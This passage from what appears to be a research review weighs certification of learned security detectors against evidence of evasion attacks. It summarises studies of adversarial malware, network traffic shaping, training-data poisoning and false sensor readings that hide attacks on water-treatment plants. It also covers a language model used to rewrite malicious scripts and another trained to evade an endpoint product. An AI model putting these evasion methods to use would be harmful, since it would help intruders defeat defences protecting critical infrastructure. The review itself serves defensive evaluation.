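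They tested their own baseline model on these files. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all levels of recall, fell from 0.9971 on ordinary test data to 0.5722. Part of this fall is due to the smaller share of malicious files, which make up half of the ordinary test data but only about 2% of the harder test. The measure drops when malicious files are rarer, even if the model recognises them just as well.

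Two other results show that the files themselves are harder to classify. The share of malicious and benign pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 4.6%, and the rarity of malware does not affect that figure. Joyce and colleagues also tested malware from families absent from the training data, and the precision-recall figure was 0.8992 even though under 1% of the files in that test were malicious.

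Joyce and colleagues selected these files because other products had missed them, and nobody built the files to evade this particular model, so they don't provide a general rate of evasion. They are still evidence against assuming that several products will always catch what one misses. However, some products on VirusTotal may lack functions that customers get, such as monitoring what a program does when it runs.

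Language models have since made malicious code easier to rewrite. In December 2024 Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a language model repeatedly rewrite malicious web scripts, guided by the scores of the company's own deep-learning detector. The detector changed its verdict to benign 88% of the time, and the researchers checked that the scripts behaved as before. Detection improved after they retrained the detector on the rewritten scripts.

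In 2025 Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank trained a small open language model to produce programs that evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial product that also monitors running programs. Avery used the product's alerts as feedback during training. About 8% of the resulting programs evaded it completely. At that rate, 28 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, though on a live network the failed attempts might give the intruder away.

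### Two studies of network detectors

Graph-based detectors represent each machine as a point and each connection between machines as a line, called an edge, and flag edges that do not fit the pattern they have learned. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) attacked three of these detectors, Argus, Euler and VGRNN, on four datasets with white-box access. They tried to hide malicious edges by adding harmless-looking ones around them.

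In four of the twelve pairings, the detector flagged no malicious edges even without evasion. In three of the other eight, adding two edges per target hid every detection. That was 352 detections for Argus and 371 for VGRNN on data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, but only three in the third pairing. Twenty added edges were enough to hide every detection in six of the eight pairings. On the CI-2017 dataset, fifty added edges hid none of Argus's 145 detections.

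The malicious connection does not change, so the attack should still work. But Zhao and Hassan added the edges to recorded data, not to a live network, and they describe their figures as an upper bound on how easy evasion can be, since few attackers would have the model. The four empty pairings also show why a certification test should not count only lost detections. A detector that catches nothing has no detections to lose, so it would get a perfect score on such a test.

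An attacker without access to a detector can still develop evasions on a substitute model. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) used eight standard methods to alter attack records until a substitute neural network classified them as benign, then ran the altered records through fifteen models, including the substitute. The models' average recall fell from 0.87 on unaltered attacks to 0.67 on a mixture of altered and unaltered ones.

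The overall recall of 0.67 makes the altered attacks look less successful than they were, because it was measured on a mixture of 205,224 altered attacks and 230,879 unaltered ones. It implies that the models missed about 55% of the altered attacks. This is close to the average success rate of 56% in the body of Alatawi's paper, although the abstract gives 41%. Combining models did not help by itself. Three ways of pooling nine of the strongest models still missed 52–60% of the altered attacks, because the models shared many of the same weaknesses.

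### Evasion with impossible numbers

Alatawi altered the feature values that the models receive, not packets, so a critic can reply that many of the altered records describe traffic that no machine could send. *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a 2026 study by Espindola, Santin and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. The researchers had white-box access to a small neural network that detects denial-of-service traffic (requests meant to overwhelm a machine), and they attacked it by changing feature values directly. They then checked whether each altered record still satisfied relationships that hold in every real flow, for instance that the mean packet length lies between the shortest and the longest.

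They used FGSM, which calculates one direction that lowers the model's score and moves along it, and PGD, which recalculates the direction after each of many small steps. The table shows the results at the largest change they allowed, as shares of the 4,788 attack records that the model had originally detected. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Features altered | Method | Evaded the model | Evaded and broke no tested relationship |
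|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 0.1% |

The highest success rate in the table, 81.3% for PGD on volume features, is almost no evidence of danger, so it would be a poor reason for a certifier to refuse a detector. The attack evaded the model 3,895 times, but all except one of those records were self-contradictory and could not exist as real traffic.

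The timing results are harder to dismiss, because most of the FGSM evasions passed every check. The checks cover only a few relationships, though, so a real sender might still be unable to produce those evasions. The tiny figures for volume don't prove that the detector is safe, because neither method tried to respect the relationships, and an attacker who did might find evasions that both missed. Espindola and colleagues also altered packets and extracted the features again. None of the resulting records broke a relationship, but the researchers did not measure how many evaded the model. The study covers one model and one kind of attack.

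### Real packets, and a classifier that learns

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) avoids impossible feature values by altering the packets themselves. It adds padding and delay to the first thirty packets of an encrypted connection so that a classifier mistakes the traffic for that of a particular permitted application. The attacker trains on a substitute model and never queries the real classifier. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers of the kind that censors use, not on intrusion detectors. The attack needs a cooperating machine at each end of the connection, but an intruder who controls a computer inside a plant and a server outside it could meet that requirement.

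On VANT, a dataset of encrypted tunnel traffic, the NetGuise attack succeeded 82.0% of the time on average across four classifiers. Under the same limits on padding and delay, three earlier attacks had success rates of 61.7% (Amoeba), 61.6% (a version of PANTS adapted to work without access to the classifier) and 18.5% (BAP). Wu and colleagues counted invalid traffic as a failure, which lowered the scores of Amoeba and BAP. They also replayed 200 of NetGuise's altered flows through a simulated network, and 80.1% still fooled the classifiers.

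These rates require NetGuise to have all thirty packets before it alters the first one, which is impossible for a sender on a live connection. When it had to work packet by packet, its average success rate fell to 33.2% on VANT and 5.6% on a dataset of mobile traffic. The 82.0% is therefore an upper bound, and the realistic rate depends heavily on the network.

Wu and colleagues also let both sides adapt. In each round, they retrained the classifier on the latest altered traffic, then retrained NetGuise against the new classifier, still giving it access to all thirty packets.

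| Times the classifier had retrained | NetGuise's success on VANT | Reduction from the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | – |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points |

Retraining clearly helps, but each round lowers NetGuise's success rate by only a little more than half as much as the round before. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off at about 39%, though four rounds are too few to rely on. The success rate of the best earlier attack fell to 17.8% after four rounds, so an evaluator who had only that attack would have thought the classifier much stronger than it was.

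The table also points to a conflict between certification and defence. A certified version that cannot change stays in the first row while attackers keep working. But retraining is also risky. Košťál and Jureček added altered malicious programs, falsely labelled as benign, to a training set. When these made up only 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained model rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

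### What a passed test is worth

Opponents of certification argue that passing a test against known attacks is weak evidence that a defence is sound, because defences have passed such tests and later been broken by attacks designed for them.

Much of the support comes from image recognition, where researchers have systematically broken other people's defences. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences recently accepted at a leading conference, and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more. Developers had already tested several of these against attacks they considered adaptive. Images are easier to alter than working programs or packets, so the failure rate may not carry over to intrusion detectors, but the mistake in testing is the same.

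Recent work on network detectors still leaves room for that mistake. Alatawi's best defence, a group of models trained partly on altered attacks, cut the attacks' average success rate to 3%. But the defence was trained on the same eight kinds of attack used in the test, and the altered records were generated with the original substitute model, not by an attacker working against the new defence. Alatawi warns against reading the result as a universal guarantee, but a vendor might omit that warning.

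Wu and colleagues report a defence with the same gap. When the classifier used the first 100 packets instead of the first 30, NetGuise's success rate on VANT fell from 82.4% to 26.1%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. The idea is promising, but NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets, so nobody yet knows how well a version designed for 100 would do.

The value of a certificate depends heavily on the quality of the test. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten detectors submitted for certification is truly hard to evade, and that all of those pass. If evaluators use only known attacks and nine in ten of the weak detectors also pass, a pass raises the probability that a detector is hard to evade from 10% to about 11%. If evaluators design new attacks for each product and only one in five of the weak detectors passes, a pass raises that probability to about 36%.

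Supporters of graded testing can fairly answer that this is an argument for better evaluators. Zhao and Hassan draw that conclusion from their own results, and recommend that developers routinely test graph-based detectors with added edges and report how many it takes to defeat them. Opponents reply that evaluators have only weeks and a limited budget, while attackers can keep trying for the whole life of the product and need to succeed only once. This is a strong objection, but it applies to every security product. It applies more strongly to learned detectors because nobody can list their blind spots.

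### How far the record can be trusted

Researchers publish attacks that succeed, and they choose targets they can download. Nobody knows how many failed attempts went unreported. The published rates therefore probably overstate how often an ordinary evasion attempt would work. There is some bias in the other direction, because criminals and intelligence services have no reason to publish what they find. Although these biases distort the rates, a single real bypass, such as Skylight Cyber's, is enough to refute a claim that a product cannot be evaded.

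The objection about layers is stronger. An intruder in a plant usually has to take several steps and may encounter detectors on workstations, the network and the process. If each of five steps independently had a 50% chance of going unnoticed, only about 3% of intrusions would escape entirely. But Alatawi's pooled models and the files that about 70 products missed show that similar detectors tend to fail together. A traffic detector and a file scanner have less in common, but none of these studies measures how often one attack evades both.

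Hardly any of this evidence comes from a working plant or hospital. Physics also limits attacks on process detectors, and some argue that real intruders seldom use evasion methods.

### Which certificates the record excludes

The record rules out a certificate that a learned detector resists evasion in general, without specifying the attacker or the changes the attacker can make. It also rules out a certificate based on a fixed list of published attacks, because a developer can train against the list. And it gives buyers good reason to reject a certificate that has no expiry date or that carries over to a retrained model without a new evaluation.

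The record of evasion does not justify rejecting every form of certification. None of these attacks contradicts a valid robustness certificate, because the detectors they evaded had no proof, though a proof that covers only small changes would exclude few of them. The record is also compatible with a grade awarded by skilled evaluators who design their own attacks and test with working programs or real packets, provided that the certificate states the access they assumed and the false-positive rate at which they tested. Argus on CI-2017 and the newer EMBER model show that some detectors are much harder to evade than others, at least with present methods, and buyers would benefit from knowing which. But such a grade covers only the attacks that were possible when the detector was tested, and a success rate does not show how long the grade will stay accurate.

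## The case that evasion is the wrong thing to certify

Some security researchers would doubt that a detector's resistance to evasion was worth certifying even if evaluators could measure it exactly. They think real intruders seldom need to evade a model deliberately, because learned detectors already fail for more ordinary reasons. The detectors miss attacks unlike those in their training data and raise more false alarms than anyone can check, and both problems get worse as the network changes. An accurate certificate against evasion could therefore give a buyer little idea of whether the detector will work. This argument combines evidence from different researchers, most of whom also want developers to test for evasion.

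### Early doubts and flawed evaluations

Sommer and Paxson made much of this argument in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They pointed out that machine learning is good at finding more of what it has already seen, as a spam filter does, but an intrusion detector has to find attacks that nobody has seen. Network traffic also varies so much that normal traffic is hard to define. When a model does report something unusual, the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack or merely odd, a problem they called the semantic gap. They thought sophisticated evasion was a small risk in many settings, because exploiting one model's quirks takes time and expertise, and most attackers at the time went after whatever sites they found vulnerable.

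Sommer and Paxson argued more from experience than from measurement, and whether their view of evasion holds depends on who is attacking. Someone who wants to shut down a particular waterworks can't move on to an easier site.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the developers had to some extent used information that a working detector would not have, such as data from the future. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits of those tests.

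When Arp and colleagues repeated some of the experiments, the Android malware detector DREBIN had a recall of 96.4% with benign apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Recall fell to 84.6% when the malicious apps came from Google Play too. A Google Play web address was one of the features that most strongly suggested a benign app, so the model had partly learned to recognize where apps came from.

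Arp and colleagues also compared Kitsune, the group of autoencoders for which Wang and colleagues later computed certified radii, with a simple rule that counts packets over ten seconds and flags unusual counts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets in a recorded botnet infection, and Kitsune caught 88.2%. They don't claim that the rule would work on a real network. The recorded attack was so conspicuous that detecting it could not justify Kitsune's complexity, and a robustness certificate for Kitsune would not solve that problem.

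Arp and colleagues nevertheless list neglecting attackers as one of the ten errors. They say detectors must be tested against an attacker who adapts to them, preferably using white-box attacks where possible. Their evidence shows that detectors fail for reasons other than evasion, but they reject the conclusion that addressing evasion can be postponed.

### What real attackers do

The most direct evidence on attackers' habits comes from a team drawn from universities and industry. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. (A gradient is the slope that many published attacks follow to lower a model's score.)

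They then examined a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. The researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasion. The other 4,500 were unlike the training data for other reasons, such as a company's new logo. The 100 suspicious pages used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo, and phishers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades.

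Among the pages that confused this detector, novel pages therefore outnumbered possible evasions by 45 to one. But the sample leaves out every page that the detector confidently passed, which is where the best evasions would be. It is also nearly impossible to tell from a page whether its maker used a gradient. In their 2023 conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The makers of those 100 pages also seem to have tried to fool the detector, with some success. The study is better evidence that attackers evade detectors with little effort than that they don't evade them.

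Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without telltale marks, not optimising an altered example. He also asks why a company should prioritise evasion when so many more common attacks already get through.

A real system also includes more than a model. Facebook's spam defence has layers that check in turn for automated activity, illegitimate accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Academic attacks typically target a content model like the one in the last layer. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning and found that 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

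They also show that the number of queries, a common measure of an attacker's effort, can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, four teams altered ten phishing pages so that all ten got past seven detectors. The winning team used 320 queries, but its two members took 42 days, part of which they spent watching their rivals' results. One person working alone used 608 queries but finished in 12 days.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider has no access to the gradients of a deployed network detector, cannot query it freely and has to keep many related features consistent. The paper treats as realistic an attacker who makes simple changes without knowing anything about the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier assessments ignored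 how often models change. An attack prepared against one version of a model may fail against the next. An intruder may also have easier options, such as switching the detector off with a stolen administrator's password. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares machine learning with cryptography, where breaking into the computer is usually much easier than breaking the mathematics.

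### Robust to altered attacks, blind to new ones

One certificate could serve both purposes if detectors that resist evasion also caught new attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested whether they do. Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and to remove some attack families from training only as a check. The alterations barely affected the detectors, but the detectors missed most flows from the families left out of training, so this mismatch became the paper's subject.

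The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded traffic. After cleaning, it held about 1.7 million flows with 82 features each. Zaro used six attack families: flooding from one source (DoS), flooding from many sources (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnets and attacks on websites. Two of the four detectors, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The other two are neural networks: a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a transformer adapted to tables (FT-Transformer). Zaro set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate and ran every experiment with five seeds, which change the sample of flows and the models' starting values.

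The attacker in these tests could change 42 features, mainly the number, size and timing of packets. The parameter ε limits how much each feature can change, on a logarithmic scale. At ε = 0.2, an attacker could multiply or divide a typical feature by about 1.9, and at ε = 0.5 by about 5. Zaro tried random changes, gradient attacks and searches that repeatedly query the detector's score. To test detection of new attacks, Zaro removed one of the six attack families from training, retrained the detector and measured how many of that family's flows it caught, then repeated this for each of the other five.

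| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Lowest result under attack, ε up to 0.2 | Lowest result under attack, ε = 0.5 | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

Random forest and XGBoost are equally robust here, but XGBoost catches only about half as many flows from unfamiliar attack families. The FT-Transformer is more robust than the 1D-CNN but slightly worse on new attacks. Robustness distinguished the tree models from the neural ones but would not have helped a buyer choose between the two tree models.

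### How a solver certifies decision trees

The figures in the table come from attacks, and a better attack might have lowered them. Zaro used an exact search to remove most of that doubt for the tree models.

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a flow has fewer than ten packets, and gives a score at the end of each branch, called a leaf. The detector combines the scores of all its trees. The result can change only when a feature crosses a value in one of the questions, so a finite number of cases covers every possible flow. There are far too many cases to list, but a mixed-integer program can search them. This is an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it by ruling out large groups of cases at once. Zaro followed a method that Kantchelian and colleagues published in 2016:

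1. Give every question a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Answers about the same feature have to agree, so a flow with fewer than five packets also has fewer than ten.
2. Give every leaf a variable z that is 1 if the flow ends there. Each tree has exactly one such leaf, and the answers along its branch have to match.
3. Restrict the features to values that the attacker can reach.
4. Ask the solver for any solution in which the combined score is below the alarm threshold τ, or Σvz < τ, where v is the score of each leaf.

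If the solver proves that there is no solution, no permitted change can hide the flow, and the flow counts as certified.

Suppose that an attacker can choose any packet count from 4 to 12, and that the detector raises an alarm when the scores from its two trees add up to 1 or more. Tree A gives 0.2 for fewer than five packets and 0.9 otherwise. Tree B gives 0.9 for fewer than ten packets and 0.2 otherwise. No flow has both fewer than five packets and at least ten, so the two trees never give 0.2 for the same flow. The lowest possible total is 1.1, and the detector always flags the flow. Adding each tree's lowest score separately gives 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that the attacker can evade detection.

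Zaro ran the search on up to 200 flows per family and seed. At ε = 0.2, the solver certified at least 99.8% of flows for random forest and, after rounding, 100.0% for XGBoost. At ε = 0.5, the figures were 98.8% and 99.3%. Across all runs, it found 55 real evasions and left 49 flows undecided. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this result applies to the model the operator runs and does not depend on voting or chance.

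The proof holds only if the other 40 features stay fixed, including the flags in packet headers and the sender's initial window size. In the work on traffic detectors, Li assumes that the attacker directly controls both. Zaro suspects, but has not checked, that the trees do well because many of their splits use features that the proof assumes are fixed. If so, an attacker with the powers Li assumes might evade the same trees far more often.

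### How much the comparison shows

A buyer who chose XGBoost for its near-perfect certificate would get a detector that missed, on average across the six attack families, about 60% of flows from a family absent from its training data, though the rate varied widely between families. Every detector caught all the DDoS flows even when trained without any, probably because they resemble the DoS flows that remained in training. XGBoost caught only 10% of port-scan flows and 4% of password-guessing flows when trained without them.

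Detectors that learn only from benign traffic did even worse. An autoencoder caught 4.6% of attack flows on average, and an isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 10.5%. Many industrial detectors also learn only from benign traffic, but plant data is more regular than the traffic in this collection, so these figures may not apply to them.

On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, detection was again higher under evasion attack than on held-out families. With three seeds, the lowest detection under attack at ε up to 0.2 was 99.8% for random forest, 99.1% for XGBoost and 96.3% for the 1D-CNN. Detection of held-out families was 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%, respectively. The gap for XGBoost was 28 points, compared with about 60 on the first dataset, so its size depends on the data. Zaro did not run the FT-Transformer on this dataset.

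Many of the altered flows could not have existed. Zaro checked eight relationships that hold in every real flow, for instance that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. Averaged over the eight, 74–93% of altered flows broke a given relationship, depending on the attack and the limit. Zaro then repeated most of the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. At ε up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate was 99.8% for both tree models, 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and 93.2% for the FT-Transformer. The gap between robustness and detection of new families remained between 24 and 70 points.

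Impossible flows are less of a problem for the exact search, because it also covers every real flow within the limits. But the limits may exclude some real flows. For example, an attacker who doubles a flow's bytes and halves its duration quadruples its bytes per second, which may exceed the limit on that feature even though the other two changes are allowed.

The study has other limits. Both datasets come from test networks, not from a plant or a hospital. There were only 32 test flows per seed for the website attacks and 221 for the botnets. When Zaro weighted the CIC-IDS2017 families by their number of flows, detection of held-out families rose to 85.1% for random forest and 70.0% for XGBoost. Nobody has proved the neural networks' robustness, so a better attack might lower their measured robustness and narrow the gap.

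Zaro shows that a detector's resistance to altered attacks is poor evidence of its resistance to new ones, but not that new attacks are the more common problem in practice. The distinction between altered and new attacks may also matter less to an intruder than to a researcher. An intruder who knows what a detector has learned can evade it by using a kind of attack that was not in its training data, and no value of ε covers this kind of evasion.

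### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate describes one model on one body of traffic, and both change. Zaro measured some of the effect using recordings that cover only five days. It trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and of the benign flows, then tested them on the latest 30%. The false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, which means 4,000 to 6,000 extra false alarms a day on a network with a million daily benign flows. The 1D-CNN's lowest detection rate under attack fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while the tree models lost less than two points. For held-out families, random forest's detection rate fell from 76.2% to 69.6%.

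If a solver has certified a flow against a model, that proof holds permanently for that flow and model, even after traffic drifts. But the claim that 99.8% of attack flows have such a proof goes out of date, because it describes the old traffic. A test result goes out of date in the same way, and also when somebody invents a better attack within the same limits.

Operators may respond to extra false alarms by raising the threshold. In the example with two trees, the certificate holds if and only if the threshold is at most 1.1. A certifier could record the lowest score an attacker can reach for each flow, so that the operator would know which certificates a new threshold invalidates. The operator couldn't work this out from a test result unless the evaluators also recorded the scores, and even then a better attack might push those scores lower.

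Retraining a detector invalidates both proofs and test results, except for guarantees that come from the design, as with monotone malware detectors. The owner can rerun the solver to check the new model, but a new test needs skilled people to devise new attacks. A retrained model may not behave like the old one. With the same design and data source, a random forest caught 81–85% of unfamiliar port scans with two of Zaro's five seeds and 23–26% with the other three.

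Retraining can change even the units of a certificate. Zaro scales each feature by its spread in the training data, so ε = 0.2 may permit larger or smaller changes to real traffic than before. Certificates would be easier to compare if their limits were in packets, bytes and seconds.

Retraining also lets in bad data. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) studied industrial detectors that keep learning from the plant's own readings. They showed that an attacker who controls some sensors can feed a neural network detector of this kind false readings until it accepts the planned attack as normal.

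Training data can also be contaminated by accident, for instance when someone exports old records without marking the periods of attack. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added attack readings to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors for the SWaT water-treatment testbed, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original data. The table shows the largest loss of F1 for each of six detectors across all kinds and amounts of contamination.

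| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean data | Attacks missed with clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 successive readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated it is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
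| PCA | Fit to a few main patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How easily it separates from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The LSTM autoencoder scored best on clean data, but mixing in 1% randomly chosen attack readings halved its score to 0.440. SWaT records one reading a second, so 1% is about 46 minutes of unlabeled attack. Adding random noise to normal readings had little effect. The more stable detectors missed more attacks on clean data, so a buyer has to give up some accuracy for stability.

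Some of these losses are probably larger than a plant would see. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random between training and testing, so a contaminated model may have learned from readings taken moments before or after the ones it was tested on. But the study is lenient in setting every threshold with clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant with contaminated records might not have.

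Contamination is a particular problem for proofs because a solver analyzes the model as trained. The solver can correctly certify that small changes to a reading do not alter the decision, even if that decision is to pass an attack as normal. Testing with fresh attacks could expose the fault, provided the evaluators' data does not come from the same faulty records.

### Whether evasion will stay rare

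Supporters of certification against evasion can reply that evasion is rare only because easier methods still work. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, they will turn to harder ones, such as evasion, when better detectors block the easy ones. Even then, they may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

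The reply is strongest for critical infrastructure. The phishing study covers attackers who work in bulk and lose little when one page fails. An attacker who has spent months getting into a power company has much more to lose from an alarm and more reason to study the detector. The small number of reported incidents is also weak evidence that evasion is rare, because a detector does not report the attacks that evade it. But even if evasion may become a threat, a detector that misses 60% of unfamiliar attacks already gives a determined intruder an easy way in, and a certificate against small alterations would not reduce that miss rate.

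Field data could settle much of this. Investigators would need a set of intrusions that people discovered without the detector's help, perhaps through a ransom note or damaged equipment. They would first check whether each attack reached the detector, and whether it raised an alarm that staff ignored. If an attack reached the detector without raising an alarm, they could remove any changes the attack did not need, such as padding, and run the rest through the same version of the model. If the model then raised an alarm, the changes had worked as evasion, whatever the attacker intended. If it still raised no alarm, that would suggest a new kind of attack, drift or a threshold that was too high.

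Sites would have to keep raw traffic and old versions of their models, and pool their cases, because each site has few. If investigators examined 30 missed intrusions and found no evasion, the true share of missed intrusions involving evasion could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence. Investigators would also have to keep counting for years and record which detector each site used. If evasion stayed rare even at sites with good detectors and determined attackers, certifiers could reasonably give priority to new attacks and false alarms, but the case for certifying resistance to evasion would be much stronger if its share grew as detectors improved.

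## Do evasion attacks work against a physical process?

Unlike the author of a malicious program, an intruder in a plant has to keep false sensor readings consistent with the physical process. For example, water flowing into a tank raises the level, so a false level reading has to fit the flow meter, the valve position and everything else the detector receives. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. Several teams have hidden attacks on water systems from learned detectors, in one case on running equipment. Another team found that attackers could stay hidden only by giving up the damage they wanted to cause.

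### From a reading to an alarm

The autoencoders described earlier rebuild the current readings and measure the error in the copy. Other process detectors predict the next readings from recent ones and compare the prediction with the actual readings. Both methods produce an error for each sensor. For example, if the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, the level should rise, so a reading that stays flat produces a large error.

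Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked an autoencoder that combines the errors d₁ to dₙ of its n sensors into one number:

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

The detector raises an alarm when the mean of ε over the last few time steps exceeds a threshold θ. Its developers set θ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal training data.

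Averaging over time reduces false alarms, but averaging over sensors can let an attacker hide a large error in one reading. Suppose that 82 sensors give readings on a scale from 0 to 1, that the alarm threshold θ is 0.002, and that ordinary noise accounts for half of it. A single false reading can add 0.001 × 82 = 0.082 to the sum of squared errors without raising an alarm, which allows an error of √0.082, or about 29% of the sensor's range. The real margin is usually smaller, because one badly wrong reading also worsens the reconstruction of related sensors. An attacker therefore has to keep the related readings consistent with the false one.

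### Hiding an attack from the detector

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, gave the attacker full knowledge of a detector for the SWaT water-treatment testbed. The detector predicted readings with an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. The attacker altered the data sent to the detector to hide physical attacks already in progress. On average, the attacker had to alter readings from 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors when the detector used only continuous readings, and from 3.74 of 26 when it also used discrete ones.

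Erba and colleagues varied how much of the plant the attacker controls. They used two water-distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 sensors, and WADI is a physical testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82 sensors. The false-positive rate was 1% on both. The table shows recall, which here means the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged.

| Sensors the attacker can alter | Method of concealment | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
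|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay of old readings | 0% | 7% |
| All | White-box | 14% | 7% |
| All | Black-box | 14% | 31% |
| Those of one controller | Replay of old readings | 36% | 64% |
| Those of one controller | White-box | 34% | 12% |
| Those of one controller | Black-box | 34% | 36% |

An attacker can replay old sensor readings without knowing anything about the detector, and this works almost perfectly if they control every sensor. On BATADAL, replay often made the attack easier to detect when the attacker controlled fewer than about 95% of the sensors, because old values from some sensors contradicted current values from the rest. The other two methods adjust readings to fit the readings around them. On WADI, the white-box attacker cut recall from 68% to 12% by altering readings from 4 of the 82 sensors.

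The black-box attacker never queried the detector and learned only from recordings of normal operation. About 16 hours of recordings were enough to cut recall on WADI to 24% if the attacker could alter every sensor. If the attacker could read and alter only one controller's sensors, recall fell only to 45%. The black-box method also worked against two other kinds of neural network on BATADAL, so changing the type of model would not have been much of a defence.

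These recall figures count time steps rather than attacks. A recall of 12% could mean that the detector flagged part of every attack, which might still alert staff in time, or that it caught a few attacks and missed the rest. The live test on WADI is more informative. The researchers installed the detector on the running testbed, carried out five physical manipulations lasting 1 to 22 minutes, and concealed them as they happened. The detector missed all five with both the white-box and the black-box method.

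The live test shows that an attacker can compute false readings fast enough. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds per time step, and the detector received new readings only every ten seconds. But the attacker controlled all 62 sensors in use, and the researchers simulated changing the readings instead of breaking into the network to do it. The test therefore gives little evidence of how hard it would be to take over that many sensors in a working plant. The researchers also trained the detector hastily, on 15 hours of data, and it raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal running.

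A plant may also run a rule checker, which compares readings with fixed rules such as the process invariants described earlier. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack to evade both the rule checker and the neural network in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They began with white-box changes to sensor and actuator values, then searched for versions that broke no rule. On data from SWaT and WADI, the attacks reduced the detectors' accuracy by more than 50% on average while passing the rule checkers. This is better evidence than evasion of a neural network alone, though its strength depends on how thorough the rules were. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that both systems, although real, are smaller than industrial plants.

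Evasion has also worked outside water systems and against detectors other than neural networks. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), which is mainly about corrupting a detector's training data, describes an earlier attack that evaded detectors for the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Those detectors included linear regression, which has few of the blind spots people associate with deep learning.

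### When the controller sees the same false reading

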